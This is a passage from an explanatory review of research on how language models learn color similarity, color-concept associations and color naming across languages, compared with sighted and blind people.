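Next they deleted parts of the fiction and retrained fastText. Deleting every sentence that contained both a color word and a word from one of the scales (about 1% of the text) made no real difference. Then they asked 100 other students for a word that goes with both members of a pair, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe, and deleted the sentences containing the common answers. This made the predictions much worse. The amount of text removed doesn't seem to explain the drop, because this deletion removed 31% of the text, while deleting the sentences containing the nearest neighbors of the color and scale words removed 80% and hurt the predictions less.

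They also recorded how far each training sentence moved "blue" along the scale from cold to hot. All of the thousand most influential sentences contained "blue", "hot" or "cold", but only a few contained more than one of these words. One of the most influential described cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine, and did not mention blue.

These experiments concern links between colors and qualities such as heat, rather than the similarity of one color to another. The same mechanism should produce both, since color words that appear with the same fruits and weather will have similar vectors. But it should also produce a good deal of noise. Almost any color word can describe a shirt, so all color words share many contexts, and "red" also appears in politics and "black" in talk of mourning.

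### A test with 18 color words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) is an early systematic comparison of the vectors of color words with the colors themselves. The color data came from an existing study in which 51 American English speakers named each of the 330 color chips with any single word they liked. The speakers used 122 different words, and the comparison covers the 18 that they used at least 100 times, including the basic terms and a few others such as "turquoise" and "maroon".

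They took vectors from three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in blanked-out words, and ELECTRA learns by spotting words that do not belong. A word's vector in these models depends on the surrounding sentence, so the researchers tried each color word alone, in random sentences from the web, and in matched sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt". They also tested two simpler sources, fastText and a set of co-occurrence counts. The counts record how much more often than chance each word of the vocabulary appears within one, two or three words of a color word.

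Their first measure compares two tables, each listing the similarity between every pair of color words. The first table uses the words' vectors. The second uses their colors in CIELAB, where a word's color is the average position of the chips that people gave that name. The score is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two tables rank the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

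For the second measure, they fitted a *linear map*, a formula that turns a vector into three CIELAB coordinates by multiplying its numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results. They fitted the map on some of the chips and tested it on the rest. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the chips and fitted the map again. The score is the share of variation in the coordinates that the real map explains, minus the share that the shuffled one explains.

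These are some of the results. For models with many layers, each score comes from the best layer, with the color words placed in matched sentences.

| Source of the vectors | Similarity tables (tau) | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| A very small version of BERT | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
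| Co-occurrence within one word | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The highest tau for any model was 0.33, which means that two entries picked at random would be in the same order in both tables about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. This figure overstates how well the models did overall. It came from one layer of RoBERTa with the color words in isolation, a condition in which the models' scores varied a great deal from layer to layer and the averages for BERT and ELECTRA were close to zero. With matched sentences, the three models averaged between 0.14 and 0.19 across their layers.

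Still, the similarity is probably real, because no setup produced a significant score when Abdou and his colleagues shuffled the 18 colors. Much of the agreement comes from broad groups of colors. In both BERT and CIELAB, for example, "violet" is close to "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "gray". Within the groups, the two orderings did not match consistently.

### What the linear map can and cannot show

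The linear map looks much more impressive than the similarity tables, partly because it has the real advantage of being able to ignore numbers in a vector that are irrelevant to color. The tables give every number equal weight, so they mix color with everything else the vector encodes about a word like "red". Abdou and his colleagues found that about 30 to 40 of the numbers in each vector explained nearly as much of the variation as the full vector did. If a model keeps its color information in a small part of each vector, the tables will understate it.

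Another, less welcome reason is how the chips are represented in the map. A language model of this kind has vectors for words, not for chips, so the researchers gave each chip the average of the vectors of the names the 51 speakers used for it, weighted by how many used each name. If 30 people called a chip "green" and 20 called it "blue", its vector is 60% "green" and 40% "blue".

Because the map is linear, its prediction for this chip must also be 60% of its prediction for "green" plus 40% of its prediction for "blue". The map therefore assigns one point in CIELAB to each of the 18 words and places every chip by averaging those points according to how people named it. Since each vector has many more numbers than there are words, a linear map can put the 18 points almost anywhere, for almost any set of vectors. Even arbitrary vectors might predict the chips' positions fairly well, as long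 as each word had a different one, because the speakers' answers already contain most of the information about where a chip lies.

The shuffled control does not rule this out. Shuffling the coordinates breaks the link between the chips and the speakers' names for them, so the map would fail on shuffled chips whether or not the word vectors contained anything about color. The control does show that the map isn't just memorizing.

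The results fit this explanation. The very small version of BERT scored 0.73 on the map, about as well as the full-size one, although its tau of 0.08 was not significantly different from zero. The co-occurrence counts scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The remaining differences may be informative, because the fitting procedure penalizes large weights and so favors vectors in which color is already easy to find. A stricter test would fit the map on 17 of the words and predict where the eighteenth belongs. Without such a test, the similarity tables provide better evidence than the map, despite their modest scores.

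A successful linear map shows that information can be extracted from a model, but not that the model uses that information when it produces text. There may also be less to extract than earlier work suggested, since Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found only weak perceptual alignment in multilingual models.

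### Which words come out best

The models' representations of warm colors such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better than those of cool colors on both of Abdou's measures. Speakers of the languages in the World Color Survey also communicate warm colors better than cool ones. Abdou and his colleagues suggest that the way people talk about warm-colored objects leaves a clearer trace in text. The result for the linear map may have a simpler explanation. English speakers use "green" and "blue" for large areas of the chart, and a map that depends on the names people give the chips cannot tell apart two chips that everyone calls "green".

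The match also depended on how people use a word. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, as "red" does in "Red Army", matched less well, while words that describe many different things and often stand directly before a noun matched better. Plain assertions like "the banana is yellow" did not seem to help, because words that occurred more often in them matched no better. That agrees with van Paridon and Lupyan, who found that sentences naming a color and a quality together added little.

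### Asking models how alike two colors are

Newer models can answer questions, so researchers can compare their judgments with people's. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colors are on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the answers with people's similarity ratings for 14 colors in a classic psychological study.

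The researchers described each color with its web color code, six characters that give the amounts of red, green and blue light to mix, so that pure red is FF0000. Every prompt also included the same three example pairs with real human ratings. The researchers averaged ten ratings of each pair from each model. GPT-4's averages had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect, and the other two models scored above 0.6.

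GPT-4 might have compared the codes arithmetically without knowing anything about colors, so Marjieh and his colleagues replaced each code with the closest standard color name, such as "electric ultramarine", "guppie green" or "bitter lime". The correlation fell only to 0.79, even though the two reddest colors now had the same name. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the codes in the prompt. The codes may still play a part, though, because lists of such names usually print the code beside each one, and GPT-4 may have learned them together.

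In another version, 17 people in the UK described the 14 colors with short tags, and GPT-4 rated the similarity of pairs of colors from their tags alone. The correlation was 0.53. So what colors remind people of captures a good part of their similarity, though clearly not all of it.

The researchers also showed GPT-4 pictures of the colors, which gave 0.77, no better than the text versions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the picture version had no example ratings and only one answer per pair. GPT-4's training included images, so its success with text may have come partly from them. Marjieh and his colleagues point out that GPT-4 improved on the older models by about as much for musical pitch (0.16) as for color (0.15). If images had been the reason, color should have gained more than pitch.

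The 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds for two reasons. First, the human ratings are old and other publications have reprinted them, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. The researchers collected new data only for pitch and spoken consonants, where GPT-4 reached 0.92 and 0.57, so its success with pitch, at least, cannot come from remembering the answers. Second, the 14 colors are all colors of the rainbow, from a violet-blue to a deep red. They include no brown, pink or gray, and no light and dark versions of the same hue, which are the cases where color vocabularies get complicated.

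### Colors and concepts

People also associate colors with things and ideas, including ideas that have no color. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison on 70 concepts, from "carrot" and "sky" to "love" and "beside". The students had rated how strongly they associated each concept with each of 71 colors spread across CIELAB. GPT-4 rated the same pairs, with each color given as a web color code.

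GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.71 with the students' ratings, or 0.73 when the researchers averaged ten answers from the model. Both figures were well below the correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the student group. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for the worst concept to 0.93 for the best. GPT-4 did well on concepts that people tie to a few specific colors and badly on concepts whose associations are spread out, such as "bird", on which people also agree less with one another. Once Mukherjee and his colleagues took this into account, it made no difference whether a concept was concrete or abstract. "Love", for example, is abstract, but people associate it with quite specific colors.

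Adding images helped in some comparisons. A version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures scored 0.76 when given colored squares and 0.80 when given the squares with their codes. The researchers could not tell whether training on images was responsible, since OpenAI does not publish how the versions differ. So they also tested a closely matched pair of open models with 4 billion parameters each. Qwen-3, which handles only text, scored just under 0.4, and Qwen-3-VL, which also handles images, scored 0.50. This suggests that images add something the small text model lacks. Abdou and his colleagues had found no major difference in a preliminary test of two older models trained on images and text.

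The associations were good enough to use in designing charts. Mukherjee's group used the ratings from the picture-reading version to pick colors for unlabeled bar charts, then asked 93 students to match each bar to a concept. The students were right 81% of the time, compared with 66% for earlier participants whose charts used colors chosen from human ratings.

An earlier version of the study with the same title, by Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), acknowledges that the human raters were American undergraduates and that the researchers prompted GPT-4 only in English. A concept like "love" or "justice" could well be associated with other colors elsewhere, and we cannot tell from the high scores whether GPT-4 would know those associations.

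Mukherjee and his colleagues point to web color codes to explain how a model trained on text could rate a shade that has no common name. Web pages contain these codes in instructions for drawing pictures and coloring backgrounds, among ordinary sentences about what the page shows. A model can therefore learn which shades go with "beach" without seeing a beach. "Text alone" thus includes numerical descriptions of color, which are far more precise than any vocabulary. Models trained on them are less like a person who has only heard others talk about color.

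### What people born blind know

People who have been blind from birth are closer to that situation. No other sense gives them a substitute for seeing color, so they have to learn about it from language. According to an intuition that the National Eye Institute (2021) traces to the philosopher John Locke, they could learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would miss any deeper understanding.

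The evidence is mostly against Locke. According to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colors form a circle. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people born blind associate colors with adjectives much as sighted people do, for example red with hot.

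*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports the finding most relevant to projection. Blind and sighted participants agreed that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and had similar ideas about why. They also expected two strawberries to match in color more often than two cars. So someone who has never seen yellow can know that "yellow" is projectible of bananas, and that one car's color is a poor guide to the next car's. Language seems to convey, at least to people, which generalizations about color are safe.

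Blind people's knowledge of color is weaker in some respects than that of sighted people. In the ratings that van Paridon and Lupyan used, blind people agreed less with one another than sighted people did (0.35 against 0.49 on a standard measure of agreement). Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately, yet did not use color when they sorted the same items into groups.

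Language models may not learn about color in the way blind people do. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colors various manufactured objects are likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which is colorful for a reason, and an instruction manual, which has little use for color. Blind people's estimates correlated with sighted people's at 0.59 on average, while GPT-4's correlated with those of both groups at 0.5.

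Blind participants often explained their answers by the object's purpose, saying, for example, that colors grab a child's attention. Hauptman and her colleagues think the participants inferred how colorful an object must be from its maker's intentions. GPT-4 gave similar reasons for the book, but it justified its estimate for the manual by citing manuals it had "seen", which a text-only model cannot have done. This is a reason to be cautious about the explanations Marjieh's group collected, in which GPT-4 attributed its similarity ratings to hue and brightness. Such explanations may reflect how people write about these judgments and be poor evidence of how the model made its own.

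Blind people also differ from language models in what they have to learn from. They can ask questions, use their other senses, and draw on a general understanding of how objects come to be the way they are. Their knowledge shows that conversation can convey a great deal about color, but evidence from models bears more directly on whether word statistics alone can convey as much.

### Similarity without boundaries

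A text-trained model that recovered the similarities between colors perfectly would still lack every speaker's sense of where one color word stops and the next begins. For example, an English speaker and a Tahitian speaker who uses *ninamu* for green, blue and blue-green can agree that a blue-green chip lies midway between a green chip and a blue one, but only the English speaker needs a boundary somewhere between the green and the blue.

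None of the similarity tests shows where language models draw the boundaries between color categories. Abdou's tables compare 18 points, each the middle of a category, and leave out how far the categories extend. His linear map depends on boundaries, but they come from the 51 speakers who named the chips, not from the language models. The ratings of Marjieh's 14 colors and Mukherjee's 71 included no category labels. When Marjieh and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the 330 chips in English and in Russian, its names matched people's less closely than one group of English speakers' names matched another's.

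*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) studies models that process images and proposes a way to measure the missing part. It compares a model's representations with human color categories while statistically controlling for the distance between the colors. If two colors that people call by the same name are closer together in the model than their distance predicts, the model has picked up something about the category, not just how the colors look. The Russian speakers who were quicker to tell light blue from dark blue showed a roughly similar effect.

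Some text does carry information about color boundaries. People argue about whether a dress is blue or green, and web pages print color names next to color codes. The pairs of names and codes are probably more useful to a model, because each ties a word to a specific point in color space, and many pairs for "green" would show where the word applies. A code specifies the same screen color in any language, but the name beside it belongs to a single language, so a model that learned boundaries this way would learn those of whichever languages supplied the names.

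## How models name colors in different languages

To find out where a model puts the boundaries between colors, researchers give it the naming test that they give to people.

### The naming test

The test uses the 330 color chips of the World Color Survey. A text-only model can't see a chip, so researchers convert each chip to a web color code and ask the model, in a particular language, to name the color. Some researchers give the model a fixed list of words, and others accept any word. Because a model may answer differently each time, they ask about each chip many times and record the most frequent answer in a naming map. Asking about the same codes in another language shows whether the language of the question changes the map.

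They also need to measure how closely a model's map matches that of a group of speakers. They usually use the *adjusted Rand index*, which depends only on how the maps group the chips, not on the words used. Two maps agree about a pair of chips if both give the two chips the same name or both give them different names. The plain Rand index is the share of all pairs (54,285 for 330 chips) on which the maps agree.

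That share is misleadingly high, because most pairs of chips have different names in any map with many words. Two maps with ten equally large categories, scattered over the chips at random, would still agree on about 82% of pairs. The adjusted index corrects for this:

adjusted index = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 82%, two maps that agree on 92% of pairs score (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

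The index doesn't depend on the words themselves, so it can be used to compare an English map with a Russian one, but it would not change if a model swapped "red" and "green" throughout. It also gives a lower score to a model that makes finer distinctions than people do. If a model splits the chips people call green evenly between "green" and "turquoise", every pair with one chip of each counts as a disagreement, even if the model uses those two words for no other chips.

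### English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues gave this test to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English and Russian. They first asked GPT-4 in each language to name 15 basic colors, and used its answers as the list of choices. Then they asked which of the 15 names best described each code, ten times per chip, shuffling the list each time. For comparison, 103 people in the UK and 51 Russians, all raised with one language, saw colored squares and chose from the same lists. These are the adjusted Rand indices between each model's map and the map of people who speak the language:

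| Model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The newest model did best in both languages, but none of the three matched English speakers as closely as two groups of English speakers matched each other. The British map scored 0.73 and 0.75 against two maps from a laboratory study of 51 speakers of American English, one based on choosing names from a list and the other on free naming. GPT-4 clearly overused "turquoise", which was its most frequent choice for 46 chips but people's most frequent choice for only 15.

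In Russian, GPT-4 separated dark blue from light blue, and also violet from lilac. The table shows how many chips each word covered:

| Russian word | GPT-4 | Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (dark blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 uses the two Russian words for blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, for 51 chips in total, and people use them for 55, so the model's blue region is about the right size. But the model seems to misplace the boundary between the two words, using *goluboy* for shades that Russian speakers call *siniy*. Its use of the two purple words is closer to people's.

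GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, also separated light from dark blue, so a model can learn the distinction from text. The test was fairly easy in that the list included both blue words and the models only had to put them in the right places. However, GPT-4 had supplied both words itself when Marjieh and colleagues asked it for basic colors in Russian.

The color codes were the same in both languages, so the colors alone can't explain the different maps. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that the language of the question might change how the model represents the colors, or that the model might represent them in one way and attach each language's words to different parts of the same space. Naming data can't show which is right, for models or for people, which is why Winawer and colleagues timed Russian speakers' color comparisons instead of relying on the names they used.

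### Twenty-two languages

Niedermann and colleagues extended the test to 22 languages, mostly European but including Arabic, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. They recruited 2,280 people online who had grown up with only the language being tested and had passed a vocabulary test in it. Each person named 50 of the chips, giving 121,108 answers in total. The researchers asked for the single word people would use for the color in everyday life, this time without a list to choose from, and told participants to avoid compounds. They had the question professionally translated into every language and asked GPT-4 the same question with a web color code, 50 times for each chip in each language.

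English speakers' maps had an adjusted Rand index of 0.70 against Dutch speakers' maps, 0.59 against Italian ones and 0.55 against Russian ones. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English, so it differed from English speakers about as much as Italian speakers did. This comparison is rough because the two studies asked the question differently. Japanese speakers' maps scored 0.42 against English ones, but much of that distance is probably noise, since two halves of the Japanese group scored only 0.43 against each other. In most other languages, the two halves scored between 0.61 and 0.80.

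GPT-4's maps changed with the language of the question, but they usually contained more words than people's maps. Here are the four languages that Niedermann and colleagues picked out as examples:

| Language | Words in people's map | Words in GPT-4's map | People's most common word | GPT-4's most common word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18 | 21 | green (84 chips) | green (36 chips) |
| German | 13 | 18 | green (87) | turquoise (55) |
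| Korean | 16 | 24 | green (65) | green (40) |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 11 | green or blue (148) | green or blue (140) |

The Vietnamese word *xanh* means green or blue, and both people and GPT-4 used it for well over a third of the color chart. When asked in German about the same color codes, GPT-4 divided that region mainly among *türkis*, *blau* and *grün*. The same model can therefore use a broad category in one language and several narrow ones in another.

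GPT-4 also differs from speakers on the German map. *Türkis* was not German speakers' most common word for any chip. GPT-4 called 21 chips *gold* and none *gelb* (yellow), while people called 14 chips *gelb* and none *gold*. Similarly, in English, people mostly used basic words like "yellow", "red" and "blue", while GPT-4 also used "peach", "bronze", "olive", "navy", "burgundy" and others. Across the languages, GPT-4 chose words that were on average rarer in ordinary text than the words people chose.

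Niedermann and colleagues think GPT-4 does this because it learned mainly from written text and lacks a sense of what is worth conveying in everyday conversation. Lists of color codes may also be responsible. "Gold", "olive", "navy", "maroon", "teal" and "turquoise" are all standard color names in web page code, each tied to an exact shade. But "bronze", "peach" and "burgundy" aren't, so these lists can't be the whole explanation.

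Niedermann and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to use more color words in languages whose speakers use more, with a correlation of 0.39. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 follows the particular language rather than only changing its vocabulary, because the study had only 25 groups of speakers (some languages had two), and with so few a correlation of this size turns up by chance about one time in twenty. On average, 59% of the color words people used also appeared in GPT-4's answers, and the shared words mostly covered similar numbers of chips, though not in Arabic. Neither the number of words nor the overlap in vocabulary can show whether GPT-4 divides up colors the way speakers of each language do. A more direct test would check whether GPT-4's Korean map is closer to Korean speakers' map than to, say, German speakers'.

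The maps could also change with the language if GPT-4 named each color in English and translated the answer. Several of its German words look like translations. *Türkis*, *Burgunder* and *Pfirsich* correspond to "turquoise", "burgundy" and "peach", which it also overuses in English. Translation could also explain the Vietnamese map, even though English has no word that covers both green and blue as *xanh* does. Vietnamese speakers can distinguish the two by adding a second word, as in *xanh lá cây* for the green of leaves, but the question ruled out compounds. Anyone translating "green" and "blue" under that rule might well write *xanh* for both.

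The Russian blues are better evidence against simple translation, because English speakers usually call both *siniy* and *goluboy* things "blue". A model that started from the English word "blue" could not determine which Russian word to use. GPT-4 could still have started from a finer English description, such as "light blue", which would be consistent with its applying *goluboy* too broadly.

GPT-4's answers also varied much less than people's. In the compression model of Zaslavsky and her colleagues, disagreement about borderline colors helps make a vocabulary efficient. GPT-4's 50 answers about a chip are more like one speaker's answer repeated 50 times than the answers of 50 speakers. A naming map doesn't show this difference because it records only the most common answer for each chip.

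### Thirty-nine models in English

Nearly all the models in these two studies came from OpenAI. Imel and Zaslavsky compared 39 models from six families, including Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, but prompted them only in English. Each prompt gave a color as three numbers between 0 and 1, for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and a list of 14 words to choose from. The words were the eleven basic English color terms plus "peach", "lavender" and "maroon", taken from the map of American English speakers' color naming that the study used as its standard.

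Many of the models did badly. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English map, but no model matched it exactly. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did noticeably worse. Many others drew fewer distinctions than English speakers do, and some of the weakest produced maps with no coherent categories. These poor results are surprising because the task is only to match a color to one of 14 common words, and all the models were trained on enormous amounts of English.

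Within a family, larger models usually did better, as did models that had gone through *instruction tuning*, a later phase of training in which a model learns from examples of requests and suitable responses. Newer and larger models than these would therefore probably match English speakers better, but an English test doesn't measure whether they would also match speakers of other languages better.

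Some of the failed maps unexpectedly resembled that of Mayoruna, a language of the western Amazon in the World Color Survey. Olmo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a small Qwen model that was given pictures of the colors produced maps that looked like Mayoruna but not much like English. Some of the vocabularies that Gemini developed in a separate experiment with made-up words also resembled Mayoruna.

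These models are very unlikely to have learned Mayoruna color words, and Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that they may have a general tendency toward humanlike categories. A more modest explanation is that the models merged some neighboring categories because they couldn't tell all 14 apart. That would produce a map with a few large, compact regions, like the maps of many languages with few color words. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had predicted in advance that the models would match a particular language.

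### When models learn to name colors

Anyone can download versions of Olmo 2 saved at different points in training, so Imel and Zaslavsky could repeat the English test on each of them. The first training stage used up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, and the second used 843 billion tokens of selected text, including academic writing and examples of instructions. The model's match with English color naming rose only slightly near the end of the first stage, then jumped within the first thousand steps of the second.

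They connect the jump with instruction tuning, which fits the pattern across the other models. But the second stage mixed instructions with academic and other high-quality text, so we can't tell which of these caused the jump. It's also unclear what the model gained. A thousand steps is very little training compared with what came before, so it seems unlikely that the model first learned what "green" means then. A simpler possibility is that it already knew a good deal about colors and learned to use that knowledge when answering a question.

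When Imel and Zaslavsky wrote "rgb=" in front of the three numbers representing a color, so that the model could tell what they stood for, its performance could improve. A poor map can therefore mean that a model didn't understand the question, so its first answers may not show its color categories. This also complicates comparisons between languages. A model with less practice at following instructions in Korean, for example, might produce a worse Korean map for reasons unrelated to color.

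### Naming colors from pictures

Models that accept images can take the test as people do, by looking at colored squares. Niedermann and colleagues tested an image-reading version of GPT-4 in all 22 languages and found that it also used more words than people. Their result probably exaggerates the difference, because they could collect only one answer per chip and did not merge rare words as they had for the text version. Imel and Zaslavsky found that images helped smaller models in the English test but did not help larger ones and sometimes made them worse, so seeing colors seems to add little for a model that can already name them from numbers.

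*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test with pictures and covers ten languages. Most studies show only the chips, which are as saturated as possible, but this one used 957 colors, including many dull and in-between shades. It showed each color 100 times to each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and let the models use any name.

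In English, all the models used a shared set of 21 names, which made up about two-thirds of the answers. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM rarely used other names, while some models, such as Qwen2.5, did so in roughly half their answers, mostly by adding "light" or "dark" to an ordinary word. In a separate test on the standard chips, the models gave the right basic term 83% to 100% of the time for the 111 chips that people name consistently. The full set of 330 also includes chips at the boundaries between categories, and on it the models agreed with two computer models of human naming only 64% to 83% of the time.

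The researchers then translated the question into nine other languages and counted the names that all the models used in each:

| Language | Color names used by every model |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 |

Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the differences to training data, which contains much more English and Chinese than any other language. They point out that Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French are closely related but have quite different counts, so the languages themselves don't explain the pattern. This seems at least partly right, and it's hard to believe that French speakers need a third as many color words as English speakers.

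These counts measure how well the six models agree in a language, not the size of each model's vocabulary. A name makes the list only if every model uses it, so one model that is weak in a language can remove words that all the others use. The Italian list contains "light gray" and "aqua green" but no plain word for green, red or yellow. The French list has no word for green either, although green was the color the models mentioned most often in French. The counts suggest that the models agree most in the languages with the most text, but they don't show where any single model puts its Italian or French color boundaries.

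Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested four versions of InternVL that have the same image-processing part but language parts of different sizes, from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The smallest version used one of the 21 common English color names in 73% of its answers, the 8-billion version in 60% and the largest in 79%. "Brown" made up 10% of the smallest version's answers but only 3% of the 8-billion version's. Because all four received the same visual information, the differences come from how the language part turns it into words, but they follow no clear trend with size.

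The word a model uses for a color also depends on the object that has the color. When the researchers put the 957 colors on computer-drawn objects, InternVL3 used words like "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers about sofas and 6% of those about cubes. Qwen2.5 used the common names for 55% of plain squares but 90% of objects. A model's name for the color of a square is therefore not an entirely reliable guide to its name for the same color on an emerald or a fruit.

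### Why naming fails with CIELAB coordinates

Several language models named colors worse from CIELAB coordinates than from web color codes, even though a fixed calculation turns one into the other. If a model's use of "green" depended only on the color, and not on how someone describes it, the model should name a color equally well from either description. GPT-4's naming got worse when Marjieh and colleagues gave it CIELAB coordinates. Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the English test with CIELAB coordinates on four of their best models, Gemini 2.0 and the large Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. All four did poorly, and their maps became much noisier.

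Unlike its color naming, GPT-4's ratings of how alike two colors are stayed close to people's when Marjieh and colleagues replaced the color codes with CIELAB coordinates. This could be because distance in CIELAB already tracks how alike two colors look, so a model can judge similarity by comparing numbers without knowing which colors they stand for. To name a color, it has to know which color the coordinates stand for.

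Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 relies heavily on web color codes when it names colors, because these codes are very common in its training data. CIELAB coordinates, by contrast, appear mostly in technical writing. The explanation also fits GPT-4's tendency to use "turquoise" and "gold", though nobody has tested it by training a model on text without the codes. Such a model might still learn where color words apply from ordinary descriptions, but it could not connect them to a chip presented as a code.

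The models may also have failed because CIELAB coordinates are hard to interpret, as well as rare. Amounts of red, green and blue light are easier. If the first number is high and the other two are low, the color is some kind of red, and a model could get quite far with a few such rules. CIELAB has one number for lightness, one that runs from green to red and one that runs from blue to yellow, and the boundary between, say, orange and brown depends on all three. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that telling the model to convert the coordinates into a web code first might fix the problem. If it did, that would show that the models know the categories but can apply them only to red, green and blue values.

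Imel and Zaslavsky take the models' failure with CIELAB coordinates to reveal a key difference between how language models and people represent color. That may be true, but people can't name colors from these coordinates either, and few could do it from web codes. The comparison is fairer when models look at pictures, and the large models did about as well with pictures as they did with numbers. The CIELAB result does show that a naming map records how a model connects words to one kind of description. Two models could produce the same map from web codes and still differ in what they know about the colors of actual things.

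### Languages with little text

All the languages in these studies have plenty of text. Niedermann and colleagues acknowledge that their 22 languages include too few from the global South, particularly South America and Africa. Marjieh and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their result holds for underrepresented languages.

Mylonas and colleagues included Himba, an unwritten language, when they collected color names. They use the number of Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of how much text a language has. English has 7.1 million, French 2.6 million, Greek 235,000 and Himba none. The World Color Survey also covers unwritten languages, so a text-trained model could learn most of the survey's 110 color vocabularies only from what linguists and other outsiders have written about them.

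The researchers paired color names that cover corresponding ranges of color across their five groups of speakers (American and British English, French, Greek and Himba). They then tested one of Anthropic's Claude models on translating between the paired names, rather than on naming color chips. One score compares the spelling of the model's translation with the expected word. The other measures the distance between the colors that speakers mean by the original word and by the translation. The two scores can differ because words that a dictionary treats as equivalent may cover different colors. English "blue", for instance, covers both Greek *galazio* (light blue) and *ble* (dark blue), so either Greek word will be wrong for some blue things.

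Mylonas and colleagues found a "lexical-perceptual disconnect" between the two scores and conclude that language models lack perceptual grounding when they translate colors. That conclusion is much broader than a test of one model can support. A translator given only the word "blue" also can't know which blue the speaker meant, so part of the disconnect may come from the task. The test does show that finding the right word and finding the right category are separate abilities, which is easy to miss in languages whose color words closely match English ones.

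A more informative test would be to have models name colors in Himba and compare their maps with Himba speakers' own. A model that used *serandu* for red chips but not pink ones would be using the Himba word with an English boundary. None of these studies asked a model to name colors in Himba or any World Color Survey language. The models whose maps resembled the Mayoruna map were answering in English.

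## What multilingual models share across languages internally

Two hypotheses could explain the naming maps that Marjieh and colleagues collected from GPT-4 in English and Russian. On the shared-structure hypothesis, a model has one internal structure of colors, and only the words for them differ by language. On the separate-structures hypothesis, the structure also differs by language, so that a light blue and a dark blue are further apart inside the model when the question is in Russian.

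To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at the model's vectors. A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each token. A series of steps called *layers* then revises these vectors in light of the preceding tokens, and after the last layer the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Outsiders can read the vectors only in models whose developers release the parameters, which excludes GPT-4, so the evidence about models' internals comes from different models than most of the evidence about naming.

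### Comparing color structure between languages

Loyola and colleagues made the most direct comparison for color. They used 8,521 short color descriptions written by people in ten languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. Most are plain, like "dark green", but some are not, like "shark skin". Each comes with the CIELAB position of the color it describes. They ran the descriptions through six models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, five that handle only text and one, PaliGemma 2, that also accepts images.

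At each layer, they averaged the vectors of a description's tokens to get one vector for the whole description. Then they computed the similarity of every pair of descriptions *i* and *j*:

*K*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)² / 2σ²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two vectors and σ is the median distance. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, two vectors at the median distance have 0.61, and two vectors twice as far apart have about 0.14. Next they *centered* the resulting table by removing the row and column averages, so that an entry is positive when two descriptions are more alike than their similarity to everything else would suggest. To compare two centered tables, *K* and *L*, they calculated:

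alignment = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) *L*(*i*, *j*) / √(Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *L*(*i*, *j*)²)

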